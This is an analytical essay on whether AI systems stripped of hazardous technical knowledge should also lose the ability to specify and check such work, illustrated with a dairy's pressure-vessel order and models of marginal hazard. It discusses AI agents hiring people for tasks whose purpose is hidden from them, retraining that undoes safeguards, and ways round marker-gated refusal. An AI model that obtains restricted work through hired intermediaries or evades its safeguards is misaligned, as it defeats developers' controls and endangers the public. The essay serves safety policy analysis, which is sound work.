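# Whether the knowledge needed to specify and check technical work is itself hazardous

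## What it means to specify, order and check technical work

An AI developer can train a system so that it never learns how to do certain kinds of dangerous technical work. The system may still be able to get that work done by ordering it from people who know how. To do so, it would have to specify what it wants, find someone to make it, and check whether the result is any good. These abilities differ from the ability to make the thing, and it is an open question whether a developer who withholds knowledge of how to make it should withhold them too.

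AI systems have begun to hire people on a small scale. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) post tasks, choose workers and pay them, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The jobs described in Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* include counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. Safety campaigners have long warned that a system without a body could do harm by paying people to act for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) adds that these people may not know what their work is for.

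The site gives agents a way to hire people, but it is poor evidence that an agent can order skilled technical work and get what it ordered. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, point out that the agent writes the task, chooses the worker and uses the result. They collected all 303 job posts visible on the site on one day and found that 99 had come in through software channels rather than the web page, though they caution that a person may be behind such a post. The median pay was $25, and 35 of the 37 jobs marked complete showed no worker positions filled.

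### Restricted systems and two kinds of knowledge

A domain-restricted system is an AI system that its developer deliberately built without knowledge of certain subjects. The more familiar safeguard is refusal, where the model has the knowledge but is trained to decline requests for it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) sorts safeguards by what they change. Refusal changes a model's outputs. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge, changes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Filtering changes its training data by removing text on the subject.

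A model that refuses still has the knowledge, which matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of retraining have usually been enough to undo safeguards added at the end of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) before training began. Their small filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, and the team measured no loss of unrelated abilities. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also note in *DETER* that knowledge kept out during training is harder to restore than knowledge removed afterwards. But the filtered models could still use the missing facts when the *Deep Ignorance* team put them in the prompt. An agent that orders technical work would routinely receive such text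 in quotations, data sheets and test reports.

A developer may also want to give different users different versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents a way to get several versions from a single training run, some with knowledge of a subject such as virology and some without. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions that trusted users might get the version with the dual-use ability and everyone else the version without it.

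A system restricted by domain can still offer a wide range of services. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) calls a system specialised if it offers outsiders only a few, well-specified services. A domain-restricted system may offer thousands. It may plan projects, draft contracts, compare prices and pay invoices, and lack only knowledge of virology. Some designers have proposed the reverse, a system that knows science and mathematics but nothing about people, so that it cannot deceive them. Such a system might know how to make something but not how to hire anyone. The problem of ordering technical work arises with systems that know people and markets well but know one technical subject badly.

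Productive knowledge is the knowledge of how to carry out a piece of technical work. Evaluative knowledge lets someone tell good technical work from bad, whether or not they could do it themselves. A specification states what the finished work must be or do, including the tests it must pass. Commissioning means getting others to do the work, which involves writing the specification, choosing the supplier, and accepting or rejecting the result.

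A specification never describes all of the work. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite studies of labour that repeatedly found that workers do more than the task on paper, and they quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Somebody without the skill to do a job can therefore write a specification for it, but will not be able to do the job from the specification alone.

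### A dairy orders a pressure vessel

Suppose a dairy orders a closed, 1,000-litre steel vessel, one metre across, to hold steam at up to 10 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014), on pressure equipment, governs the order. It defines a manufacturer to include anyone who has such equipment designed or made and then uses it for their own purposes. Even if nobody at the dairy can weld, the dairy could therefore have a manufacturer's duties, including assessing whether the vessel conforms to the law or having someone else assess it.

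The specification starts with facts about the dairy, such as what goes into the vessel, how hot it gets, how often it fills and empties, and where it will stand. An annex to the European Union directive lists loadings that include internal and external pressure, working and surrounding temperatures, wind, earthquake, and the mass of the contents in service and during testing. A newcomer could easily miss the mass during testing. Steam weighs very little, but the usual test fills the vessel with water, and 1,000 litres of water put a tonne on the legs and the floor.

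The specification then covers the corrosion allowance, an opening for internal examination, the documents that must come with the steel, the share of the welds to be examined, and the test pressure. It doesn't have to give the welding current or the order of the seams, which the dairy leaves to the fabricator.

Checking is harder to delegate, and it takes four forms: running acceptance tests, inspecting the process, choosing between rival proposals, and diagnosing failures.

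An acceptance test checks the finished product and requires no knowledge of how it was made. For the vessel this is the hydrostatic test, in which workers fill the vessel with water, raise the pressure above anything it will meet in service and look for leaks. The directive requires a test pressure of at least 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure, which for the dairy is 14.3 bar, or 1.25 times the greatest loading in service, adjusted for temperature, whichever is greater. The adjustment is needed because hot steel is weaker than cold steel. If the dairy's steel may carry 20 per cent more stress cold than at steam temperature, 10 bar in service corresponds to 12 bar in a cold test, and the dairy must test at 1.25 times that, or at least 15 bar. Engineers Edge's *Hydrostatic Pressure Tests ASME Pressure Vessels* gives the American rule as 1.3 times the maximum working pressure with a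 similar correction for temperature, which is 15.6 bar for the same steel.

The test procedure is also public. Under the boiler rule that the Wisconsin State Legislature publishes, the tester gradually raises the pressure to at least one and a half times the working pressure. The tester may then lower it to the working pressure before looking closely for leaks. Someone who knows nothing about welding could follow these steps and read the gauge.

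A pass proves that this vessel, on this day, held a steady load of 1.5 times its working pressure. It doesn't show whether the vessel will withstand ten years of heating and cooling, or whether the contents will corrode the steel. The directive covers these matters in its requirements for materials. The steel must resist the vessel's contents, must not age badly, and must be tough enough, which generally means that it stretches by at least 14 per cent before it breaks and absorbs at least 27 joules in an impact test. The dairy sees only the steelmaker's documents about these properties.

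Inspecting the process means examining how the makers work. Some of this has to happen while the vessel is still open, because inspectors can't see certain parts afterwards, and the directive provides for that. For all but the lowest of its four hazard categories, an independent body must approve the welders and their procedures. For the top two, such a body must also approve the people who examine the welds.

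An examiner makes a weld radiograph, a shadow picture of the seam, by passing X-rays or gamma rays through the metal. Gas pores appear as dark round spots, trapped slag as ragged dark patches, and places where the molten metal never joined the plate as thin straight lines. The examiner first decides whether the picture is sharp enough to show flaws, then whether a mark is a flaw in the metal or a scratch on the film, and then whether the standard permits a flaw of that type and length. A crack at right angles to the beam may leave no mark. To judge what the film could have missed, the examiner must know how the welder prepared and filled the joint, and which faults that method tends to produce. Reading radiographs therefore belongs with inspection of the process, even though the film shows the product. A person can learn all of this without being able to lay a sound weld, but knowing how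 welds go wrong is a good part of knowing how to weld, so evaluative and productive knowledge overlap here.

Choosing between rival proposals comes before there is anything to test. One fabricator offers the dairy a thin wall with full examination of the seams, another a thicker wall and no examination beyond looking. Both offers can be lawful. The directive lets a designer count a welded joint at full strength only if tests confirm that the whole series of joints has no significant defects. With random testing the joint counts at no more than 0.85 of full strength, and with visual inspection alone at no more than 0.7. For a thin cylinder the wall thickness *t* is roughly

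*t* = *pD* / (2*fz*)

where *p* is the pressure, *D* the diameter, *f* the stress that the steel may carry and *z* the joint coefficient. At 10 bar (1 megapascal), with a diameter of 1,000 millimetres and an assumed *f* of 140 megapascals, the wall comes to 3.6 millimetres with full testing, 4.2 with random testing and 5.1 with visual inspection alone. The second fabricator makes up in steel for what nobody has checked. The dairy can compare the two prices, but it would need an engineer to say which vessel will last longer.

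The European Union's *Directive 2014/29/EU* (2014), on simple pressure vessels, allows a cruder version of the same trade-off. Instead of providing a calculation, the maker may show by experiment that the wall resists five times the maximum working pressure with no more than 1 per cent permanent stretch. A buyer can therefore manage with less evaluative knowledge by ordering a larger safety margin, provided material is cheap and weight does not matter. This option is not available for a product that has to work within narrow limits.

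Diagnosis begins when something fails. If the vessel leaks at 12 bar, a buyer who has only the pressure test can reject it and order another without knowing why it leaked. The cause could be the steel, the welder, the procedure, the fit of the plates or a drawing that called for a joint nobody could weld properly, and each has a different remedy. Someone who can name the cause can usually say what to do differently next time, so diagnosis is closer to productive knowledge than any other kind of checking.

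Even a careful dairy takes a good deal on trust. It cannot tell by itself whether the steel matches its certificate, whether the radiograph shows the seam on its own vessel, or whether the welder followed the approved procedure. The pressure test cannot catch an omission from the specification, because the test figures come from the specification. If the dairy forgets to mention that the vessel will heat up and cool down forty times a day, the vessel may pass at 15 bar and crack from fatigue some years later. Buyers of ordinary goods fill most of these gaps by paying for other people's evaluative knowledge, and the law provides for approved inspectors who sell it. Buyers of something illegal have no such inspectors, so they would have to supply more of the knowledge themselves or get it from an AI system.

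### Marginal hazard

Knowing how to read a weld radiograph is harmless in almost anyone's hands, and so is most evaluative knowledge taken alone. The useful measure is marginal hazard, which is how much a piece of knowledge raises the chance of harm, given everything else the actor has or can buy. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the idea.

chance of success = specifying × obtaining the work × checking

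Each factor is a probability that assumes the steps before it went well. Take 0.9 for writing an adequate specification and 0.3 for buying the work. An actor who checks badly, at 0.1, succeeds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.027. If an AI system raises the checking factor to 0.8, the total becomes 0.216. That is eight times as high, and the ratio stays at eight whatever the first two factors are, so long as neither is zero. The absolute rise depends heavily on whether the work is for sale:

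| Chance of obtaining the work | Total with weak checking (0.1) | Total with strong checking (0.8) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.648 | 0.567 |

Better checking doesn't help an actor who can neither do the work nor buy it. It also doesn't help an actor who can already hire a good inspector, since that actor's checking factor was 0.8 before the AI system was available. The same knowledge can therefore create a large marginal hazard when one actor has it and none when another does.

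The model overstates the value of checking in one respect and understates it in another. An honest and skilled supplier delivers something that works whether or not the buyer can check it, so 0.1 is too low for anyone who can find such a supplier. The factors are also not independent, because a buyer who recognises a bad delivery can order again. With three independent suppliers at 0.3 each, the chance that at least one delivers is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657, and the total with strong checking rises from 0.216 to 0.473. A buyer who cannot tell good deliveries from bad ones gains much less from the extra orders.

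## Three answers to whether a restricted system may keep evaluative knowledge

A developer who has removed productive knowledge of a subject from a system must still decide whether the system may keep its evaluative knowledge. One answer is to withhold both, so that the system can neither do the work nor judge it. A second is to withhold only the methods and let the system keep its ability to judge the work. The third is that the two cannot be separated, because no one can properly judge the work without knowing the methods.

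Few people have argued explicitly for any of these answers. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, and Esvelt (2021), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, come closest to arguing for withholding both, since each treats knowing what to look for as dangerous in itself. Most of the argument about judging and doing comes from a debate over whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. That debate was not about hazardous knowledge, so applying its arguments here is an inference.

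### Withhold both

The case for withholding both kinds of knowledge starts from a market. It has four premises:

1. People who can do the work will do it for money without asking much about its purpose.
2. The actor does not know which of many possible things to order, or cannot tell a good delivery from a bad one.
3. A system with evaluative knowledge can supply what the actor lacks.
4. The actor has no other source that is as cheap and as discreet.

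If all four hold, a developer who removes only the methods takes away what the actor could have bought anyway and leaves in place the knowledge the actor lacked.

Bostrom, a philosopher, gives the best account of why knowing what technical work to order matters. He defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible is enough to make others try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one already available in a library.

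Attention hazards exist because there are so many ways to do harm. Bostrom writes that an adversary "faces a vast search task", and anyone who singles out the few potent options shortens the search. He adds that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. Bostrom does not discuss restricted AI systems, but his distinctions apply well to them. A recipe is mostly a data hazard, while the ability to rank options is mostly an attention hazard, and a developer who filters out recipes may leave that ability intact.

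A harmless example shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose that the dairy needs a lining for a tank. Suppliers offer fifty linings, only two of them would survive the dairy's cleaning fluid, and the dairy can afford to try three. If it picks at random, the chance that it tries at least one good lining is

1 − (48 × 47 × 46) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.12

If an adviser cuts the list to five, including both good ones, only one of the ten ways to pick three misses both, so the chance of picking at least one good one rises to 0.9. The adviser has not told the dairy how to make or apply a lining. The earlier model of specifying, obtaining and checking used a 0.9 chance of an adequate specification, which assumes that the buyer knows what to ask for. If the buyer doesn't, help with selection may be worth as much as help with checking.

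Esvelt, a biologist, applied this reasoning when he warned the committee about efforts to identify which viruses could cause a pandemic. He argued that such efforts would create a danger whatever their motive, because many people can already produce viruses. His argument therefore does not depend on a market. But it concerns new findings, and a system trained on published text mostly has old ones. A more relevant worry for such a system is Bostrom's attention hazard, in which the system picks out the few public facts that matter.

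The same knowledge has defensive uses. *Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification* (2024), a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines mathematical modelling with experts' estimates to weigh the research that worries Esvelt. It compares the risks of accident and misuse with the benefits that supporters expect, which are better-targeted efforts to stop viruses from crossing into humans and faster work on vaccines and treatments. If a developer withholds a system's judgement about a subject, people who would use it for defence lose access to it too.

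Bostrom's typology also includes the hazard that trade can fail when sellers know much more than buyers. In his example, used-car buyers fear that any car on offer is a bad one, so they offer little, and the owners of good cars don't sell. Bostrom lists this as a harm because it prevents trades that both sides would want. In an illicit trade, the same failure protects the public, and evaluative knowledge would remove that protection by helping buyers tell good products from bad ones.

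Suppose a finished job is worth 100 to the buyer. Half the suppliers are competent and want 60 for it. The other half are incompetent, want 20, and deliver something useless. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 50, the average value of the work delivered by the two groups. Competent suppliers will refuse that price, leaving only the incompetent ones. A buyer who can check the work may instead promise 70 if it passes, which attracts competent suppliers and deters the rest. Better checking therefore improves the buyer's chance of obtaining good work as well as recognising it, which is another reason why the factors in the earlier model are not independent.

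Withholding judgement can also backfire. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often do, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. A restricted system invites this inference because anyone can question it to find where its knowledge stops. If the developer has removed only the ability to judge a handful of items, this questioning can reveal which items they are, whereas removing all of virology reveals very little. Withholding both is therefore safest when the cut is broad, which is also when ordinary users lose the most.

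Bostrom's paper also does not establish how much any of this matters, since he says he is cataloguing possible harms, not estimating how common or serious they are. He adds that the best response to an information hazard is often no response, that ignorance has its own dangers, and that policies restricting information have historically often served special interests. His typology makes it plausible that selection is the missing part for some actors. Whether that is true in a given subject depends on who sells what there and on what the actor already knows.

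### Withhold the methods only

A developer might accept that commissioning technical work can be dangerous and still let the system keep its ability to judge results. One reason is that many results are easy for anyone to judge, and withholding the system's judgement of these denies the actor almost nothing.

The clearest statement of when this is so comes from an exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, johnswentworth (2023) argued that people who don't understand a subject generally fail when they try to buy expert work in it. A commenter, DirectedEvolution, replied with examples of products that were hard to make but easy to judge. Anyone could see that the iPhone made calls and played music, and that the Apollo 11 astronauts reached the Moon and came home. President Kennedy could have known nothing about rockets and still promised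 $500 million to whichever American organisation managed a landing.

DirectedEvolution concluded from these cases that a buyer needs no expertise if three conditions are met: a non-expert can verify that the project has succeeded, the buyer can announce a reward that is credible and large enough, and some group of experts can do the work. If that is right, and the actor can already judge the result, a restricted system's judgement adds no hazard. Removing it would make the system worse for everybody else without making it safer.

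However, the conditions are harder to meet in secret than in public. Someone with an illegal purpose cannot advertise a prize. An easily visible result also helps little if the buyer can see it only by using the product. The Moon landing was easy to verify on the day, but two years earlier a layman would have found it much harder to say which of two rocket designs would get there. DirectedEvolution also gives an example in which offering a reward would not have worked. Louis XV of France had money and status to offer for a smallpox vaccine, and such a vaccine was achievable. But his age had no standard way to find out whether a medicine worked, so no reward could have bought him a good vaccine.

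The other reason to leave judgement in place is that the system may need it to refuse dangerous work. An agent that takes orders from many users will sometimes receive an order for such work, which may not be labelled as dangerous. If the system understands the subject, it might recognise what the parts of the order would produce together. Without that understanding, it could do the work without recognising its purpose, as the hired people in Krook's account may.

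*Mark, Don't Erase* describes a model that keeps its knowledge and refuses by default. In training, the model learns to give the hazardous answer when a special marker is present and to refuse otherwise. The operator's software writes the marker, and the model still refuses if a user pastes the marker into a request. Such a model at least has the knowledge to recognise what it is refusing. The paper acknowledges that someone might get round the marker, and it recommends the method only as one of several layers of protection.

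Evaluative knowledge may still not be enough for a model to refuse well. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety training teaches a model to react to how legitimate a request seems. In grey areas, a model cannot make an informed decision without trustworthy information about the real world, and attackers can invent a context for it. Evaluative knowledge does not supply that information. A system might correctly judge that a valve is well made without knowing whether the customer is a brewery.

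It also takes less knowledge to recognise dangerous work than to tell whether the work is any good. A pharmacist's assistant can learn from a list which medicines need a prescription without being able to tell a sound batch from a spoiled one. A developer could give a restricted system a similar list, or place a separate screening model in front of it. Lists fail when someone splits a request into parts that each look harmless, and the system or the screening model then needs to understand how the parts fit together. But recognising that the parts combine into something dangerous is a different task from judging whether it would work. The need to refuse is therefore a good reason for a system to keep coarse knowledge of a subject, but a much weaker reason to keep all of its ability to judge quality.

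### Nothing separate to withhold

Both of the answers so far assume that a system could judge work that it does not know how to do. The argument against this assumption runs as follows:

1. The qualities that make difficult work good or bad do not all show in the finished product.
2. To judge the hidden ones, someone has to know how such work goes wrong, and that is a large part of knowing how to do it.
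3. A buyer without this knowledge accepts bad work and does not notice, so further orders bring no improvement.

A developer who believes this can remove the methods and expect the ability to commission to disappear with them.

The fullest defence of these premises is johnswentworth's post on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. The client cannot tell that her specification is impossible, so she is in trouble before there is any work to check. Choosing a supplier is no easier. Johnswentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who observed that a company without taste cannot make its products beautiful by hiring a great designer, since it would not recognise one. Portfolios and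 awards do not reliably identify one, because they also depend on fashion and connections.

His third point is the most serious problem for a would-be buyer. People usually cope with ignorance by trial and error, but that doesn't work for a client who cannot tell that anything is wrong. In the earlier model, repeat orders do little for a buyer who checks badly, for the same reason.

Johnswentworth thinks hidden defects are normal even in simple goods. In his June 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he looks at the things in his house, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find defects that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these defects, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

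If all clients are this helpless, a restricted system would be too, and the developer would need no further protection against commissioning. Johnswentworth doesn't draw this conclusion, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In the most popular reply to the 2023 post, Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument proves too much, since people delegate mental work all the time and no chief executive could personally design a modern phone or airliner. Paulson argued that delegation works because being confident in a piece of work is very often easier than doing it.

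Johnswentworth answered that successful cases mostly have one of three features: the client could have done the work personally, piece by piece; the client only wants to keep up appearances; or the product is standardised, and experts can tell when another expert gets it wrong. He gives doctors as an example, since placebos easily fool patients, while other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

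The exception for standardised products matters a great deal for hazard. A restricted system could order a routine service competently without any judgement of its own, because the trade has already settled what a good result looks like. Routine services are also the most likely to be for sale. A buyer's ignorance therefore offers less protection when the work is routine and widely sold than when it is novel and made to order, with no agreed standard for a good result.

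Vanessa Kosoy raises a more general objection in a review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, saying that the post does not fully engage with the principle that validating an idea is easier than generating it. Kosoy argues that if the principle were mostly false, marketplaces of ideas would not work, and a person who solved a hard problem could hardly convince anyone of the solution. Science does progress when discoverers persuade others, but most of those others are specialists in the same field, so their judgments do not show how well someone with no methods at all could judge.

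Research on machine learning offers at most indirect support for the view that the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable, because the entanglement it describes is between a dangerous subject and everything else a model has learned. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes hazardous knowledge as deeply entangled with a model's general ability, since both sit in the same learned numbers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* cites work which found that abilities are hard to define, hard to remove without side effects and hard to trace to particular training texts. This entanglement may not be permanent. The first paper proposes adding new components to a model, steering the hazardous knowledge into them and cutting them out before release. The trimmed model matched the best of nine unlearning methods at removing the knowledge, and it alone kept the knowledge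 out under further training. Separating judging from doing within one subject requires a finer distinction than removing a whole subject, so this result gives little assurance that it can be done.

The premises also imply that if nobody can judge the work without the methods, every system that a developer allows to judge it has the methods. A developer might want a system that reviews safety plans, helps inspectors or referees papers in the restricted subject. On this view, that system must have productive knowledge, so the developer cannot truthfully promise that it can check the work but not do it, and has to guard it as closely as a system that does the work.

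Such a system might also reveal the methods while doing its job. A weld examiner who explains each rejection is teaching the welder. Similarly, a user could piece together the methods by submitting one bad plan after another and asking what was wrong with each. A developer who believes the two kinds of knowledge can't be separated can therefore offer only a system with both or a system with neither.

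### Why easy checking is bad news here

In the debate about supervising AI, the claim that checking work is easier than doing it is a reason for hope. Leike (2023), who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, put it forward in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* as a general principle with a few exceptions, such as cryptography. He wanted to know how people could supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to assess alone. He pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and that shoppers can choose between smartphones they could not build.

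Leike expected AI assistance to make checking easier still. A programmer who would never have found a bug in a large body of code can confirm it once a model points to the line and to the input that triggers it. He also described an experiment in which people judging summaries found more flaws when they had critiques written by a model, though he called the effect subtle so far.

For Leike, easy checking lets a human supervisor stay in charge of an AI system that knows more. In commissioning, it lets a restricted system or its user stay in charge of a hired specialist who knows more. The developer removed the methods so that nobody could use the system to get such work done, but people still can if the work is for sale. The better Leike's principle holds, the less a developer achieves by removing methods alone. His experiment adds to the worry because it suggests that a system's judgement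 can pass to its user.

The debates about supervision and misuse differ in how good the work has to be. In a reply to critics of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, johnswentworth says that a single property that people need to survive and cannot verify is enough to make outsourcing alignment fail. A supervisor has to get every such property right. Someone who wants to do harm may only need the product to work once, and may not mind if it is unreliable or endangers its makers. Evidence that buyers overlook important faults is therefore a strong reason to worry about supervision, but a much weaker reason not to worry about misuse.

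Other differences favour the public. Leike's shopper has reviews, guarantees and a right to return the phone. A buyer with an illegal purpose has none of these and cannot test goods openly, so suppliers can cheat, and the buyer may struggle to check goods that would be easy to check in a shop.

Checking work can be easier than doing it and still be hard. A commenter on the 2024 post complained that it conflated "easier than doing" with "easy". Relative difficulty often matters most for supervision, because people can use it to judge whether they gain by delegating, but absolute difficulty matters more for hazard. If a check is so simple that the actor needs no help, a system's judgement adds nothing. A system without methods could do the most to help someone commission the work when the checks are far easier than the work itself but still beyond most people.

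### Where each answer holds

Each answer is right under some conditions. Which one is right depends largely on whether someone who doesn't know the methods can check the work, and whether the actor can pay someone else to do it.

| | Checking is easy: a judge can manage without the methods | Checking is hard: a judge needs the methods |
|---|---|---|
| **The doing is for sale** | Removing the methods leaves a system that can commission. This is the case for withholding both. | Removing the methods removes the checking as well. There is nothing separate to withhold, and a system that can check has the methods. |
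| **The doing is not for sale** | The methods are the missing part. Withholding them is enough, and the judgement can stay. | Withholding the methods is again enough. The judgement goes with them, whether or not the developer wanted to keep it. |

The following figures, all invented, illustrate how much is at stake in each case. The example uses the earlier model and keeps the chance of specifying the work at 0.9. The chance of obtaining the work is 0.9 where it is for sale. Where it is not, the chance is 0.05, or 0.5 with the help of a system that has the methods. The actor's chance of checking the work is 0.1 alone and 0.8 with a system that has evaluative knowledge.

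| Situation | Unrestricted system | Methods removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For sale, checking easy | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.081 |
| For sale, checking hard | 0.648 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Not for sale, checking easy | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.0045 |
| Not for sale, checking hard | 0.36 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

The decision about evaluative knowledge matters most where the work is for sale and checking is easy. There, removing the methods alone does not lower the chance of success, but removing the judgement as well cuts it by seven-eighths. Where the work is not for sale, removing the methods accounts for most of the reduction. Removing the judgement too lowers the chance by about another 0.03 if checking is easy and not at all if it is hard.

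The result for easy checking depends on the assumption that the actor checks badly without help. If any layman could check at 0.8, every entry in the first row would be 0.648. No restriction on the system would then help, and the developer would have to rely on controls on the suppliers. Defenders of withholding only the methods have this situation in mind when they say that anyone can judge a result.

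Real projects rarely fit into one cell. The dairy's order involved checks of very different difficulty, from reading a gauge to finding the cause of a leak. A project may also need ten services that are for sale and one that is not, and the missing one then limits what the project can do. The boundary between the rows can also move, because work that nobody will sell today may become a commercial service in a few years. A developer who kept a system's judgement because there was nobody to hire would then have to reconsider.

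### Five questions of fact

Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to facts, and evidence on five questions would go a long way towards settling it.

1. **Is checking easier than doing?** The arguments range from programs that nobody can prove will ever stop to the trouble of reviewing code that a contractor wrote. The more often a judge without the methods does well, the stronger the case for withholding both.
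2. **Can a reliable test become a means of production?** Someone with a good enough test might generate candidates and keep whatever passes, much as researchers once inverted a model that predicted toxicity. Judgement would then be dangerous even where nobody sells the work, and withholding only the methods would lose its safest ground.
3. **How much must a buyer know to get expert work from strangers?** If ignorant buyers regularly get good work, a system needs little evaluative knowledge to commission it, and removing that knowledge would protect less than the invented numbers suggest. If they regularly fail, a system that could advise them would make a large difference.
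4. **Can training remove the ability to do and leave the ability to judge?** If the two always disappear together, a developer cannot build a system that judges without knowing the methods, whatever the other evidence recommends.
5. **Have secrecy rules and inspections kept requirements apart from methods?** Governments have long had to decide how much an inspector or a contractor may know about work that they want to control. If they have managed to tell people what a finished item must do while hiding how to make it, the two kinds of knowledge can be kept apart in practice, at least among people.

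## Whether checking is easier than doing

Withholding both kinds of knowledge makes most sense where someone can check technical work without being able to do it. Many people assume this is usually the case, partly because a famous conjecture in computer science seems to imply that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking a friend to recover them from the product. The friend has practically no chance of finding them, but anyone who has the primes can check them in a split second.

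Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the problem gets larger. They call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. When *n* doubles from 50 to 100, *n*² rises from 2,500 to 10,000, while 2ⁿ rises from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check with a fast method.

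One problem in NP is deciding whether a network contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. For a network of 20 points, the proof is a list of the points in order, and the checker only has to confirm that each of the 20 steps follows an existing link. Finding a cycle by trying every possible route could take 19!/2 attempts, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Better searches exist, but nobody knows one that is fast on every large network.

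Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can confirm the answer without a proof. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If the conjecture is true, some problems cannot be solved quickly even though proofs of their answers can be checked quickly.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, johnswentworth argues that the P ≠ NP conjecture implies much less about checking than people suppose. A problem belongs to NP only if its answers are easy to check, so the conjecture compares checking with doing only for such problems. It gives no reason to expect that answers to other problems will be easy to check.

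A commenter defended the more general claim, arguing that for any yes-or-no problem, checking can't be harder than solving if people are free to choose what counts as a proof, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem from scratch. This is correct, but it requires a checker who knows how to solve the problem. A domain-restricted system can't redo a doubtful calculation the way an engineer could, because its developer removed the knowledge it would need.

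Most things that people buy are not problems of this kind. In a discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one commenter gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves the buyer's long-term values. Another replies that the obstacle there is that nobody can write down what would count as the right answer, not a lack of computing power. If the buyer could write a quick formula for scoring refrigerators, the rest would be easy. A specification partly solves this problem by turning a vague wish into requirements that someone can test.

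### A program that halts

johnswentworth uses computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running, as a counterexample to the general claim that checking is easier than doing. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a single word and then stops is enough. But no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

The standard proof starts from the assumption that a checker can correctly predict whether any program will halt. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will halt and halting if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker is wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

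Some commenters thought the comparison unfair, because the writer has to produce only one program while the checker has to handle any program. One suggested a better example, the semiprime, a number made by multiplying two primes. It is easy to make a large semiprime and very hard to recognise one from the number alone. But if the maker supplies the two primes with the number, the check is as quick as in Cook's example. How hard something is to check therefore depends partly on what the supplier has to deliver with it.

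Leike offered handwritten signatures as an exception to his principle that checking is easier than doing, since it is easier to sign a piece of paper than to decide whether a scribble is somebody's signature. A member of his audience pointed out that digital signatures are the opposite, because only the holder of a secret key can make one but everyone can verify it. Digital signatures are easy to check by design, and a buyer can sometimes make technical work easier to check by specifying what evidence must come with it.

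The main reply to the halting example was that a buyer does not have to accept difficult cases. One commenter imagined asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.000001 inches, the buyer would need very precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller one instead. Likewise, a buyer who wants a program that halts can send back any program that does not obviously halt. Another commenter would also send back any program that came with a proof too hard to follow. A buyer who follows this rule will reject some good work, but that matters little if suppliers are willing to try again.

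The rejoinder was that this fails against a supplier who is trying to deceive. The buyer sends back work that looks doubtful, so a dishonest supplier will try to produce bad work that looks fine. The rejoinder's second point was that checking is easy in everyday examples only because people tolerate some mistakes. Reviewing a scientific paper, for instance, is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

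The first commenter accepted that deliberately hidden flaws are hard to find, but argued that they are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out. He had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could soon recognise the trick after an explanation. On this view, a buyer could pay a second expert to look for flaws, then check only the ones that expert reports.

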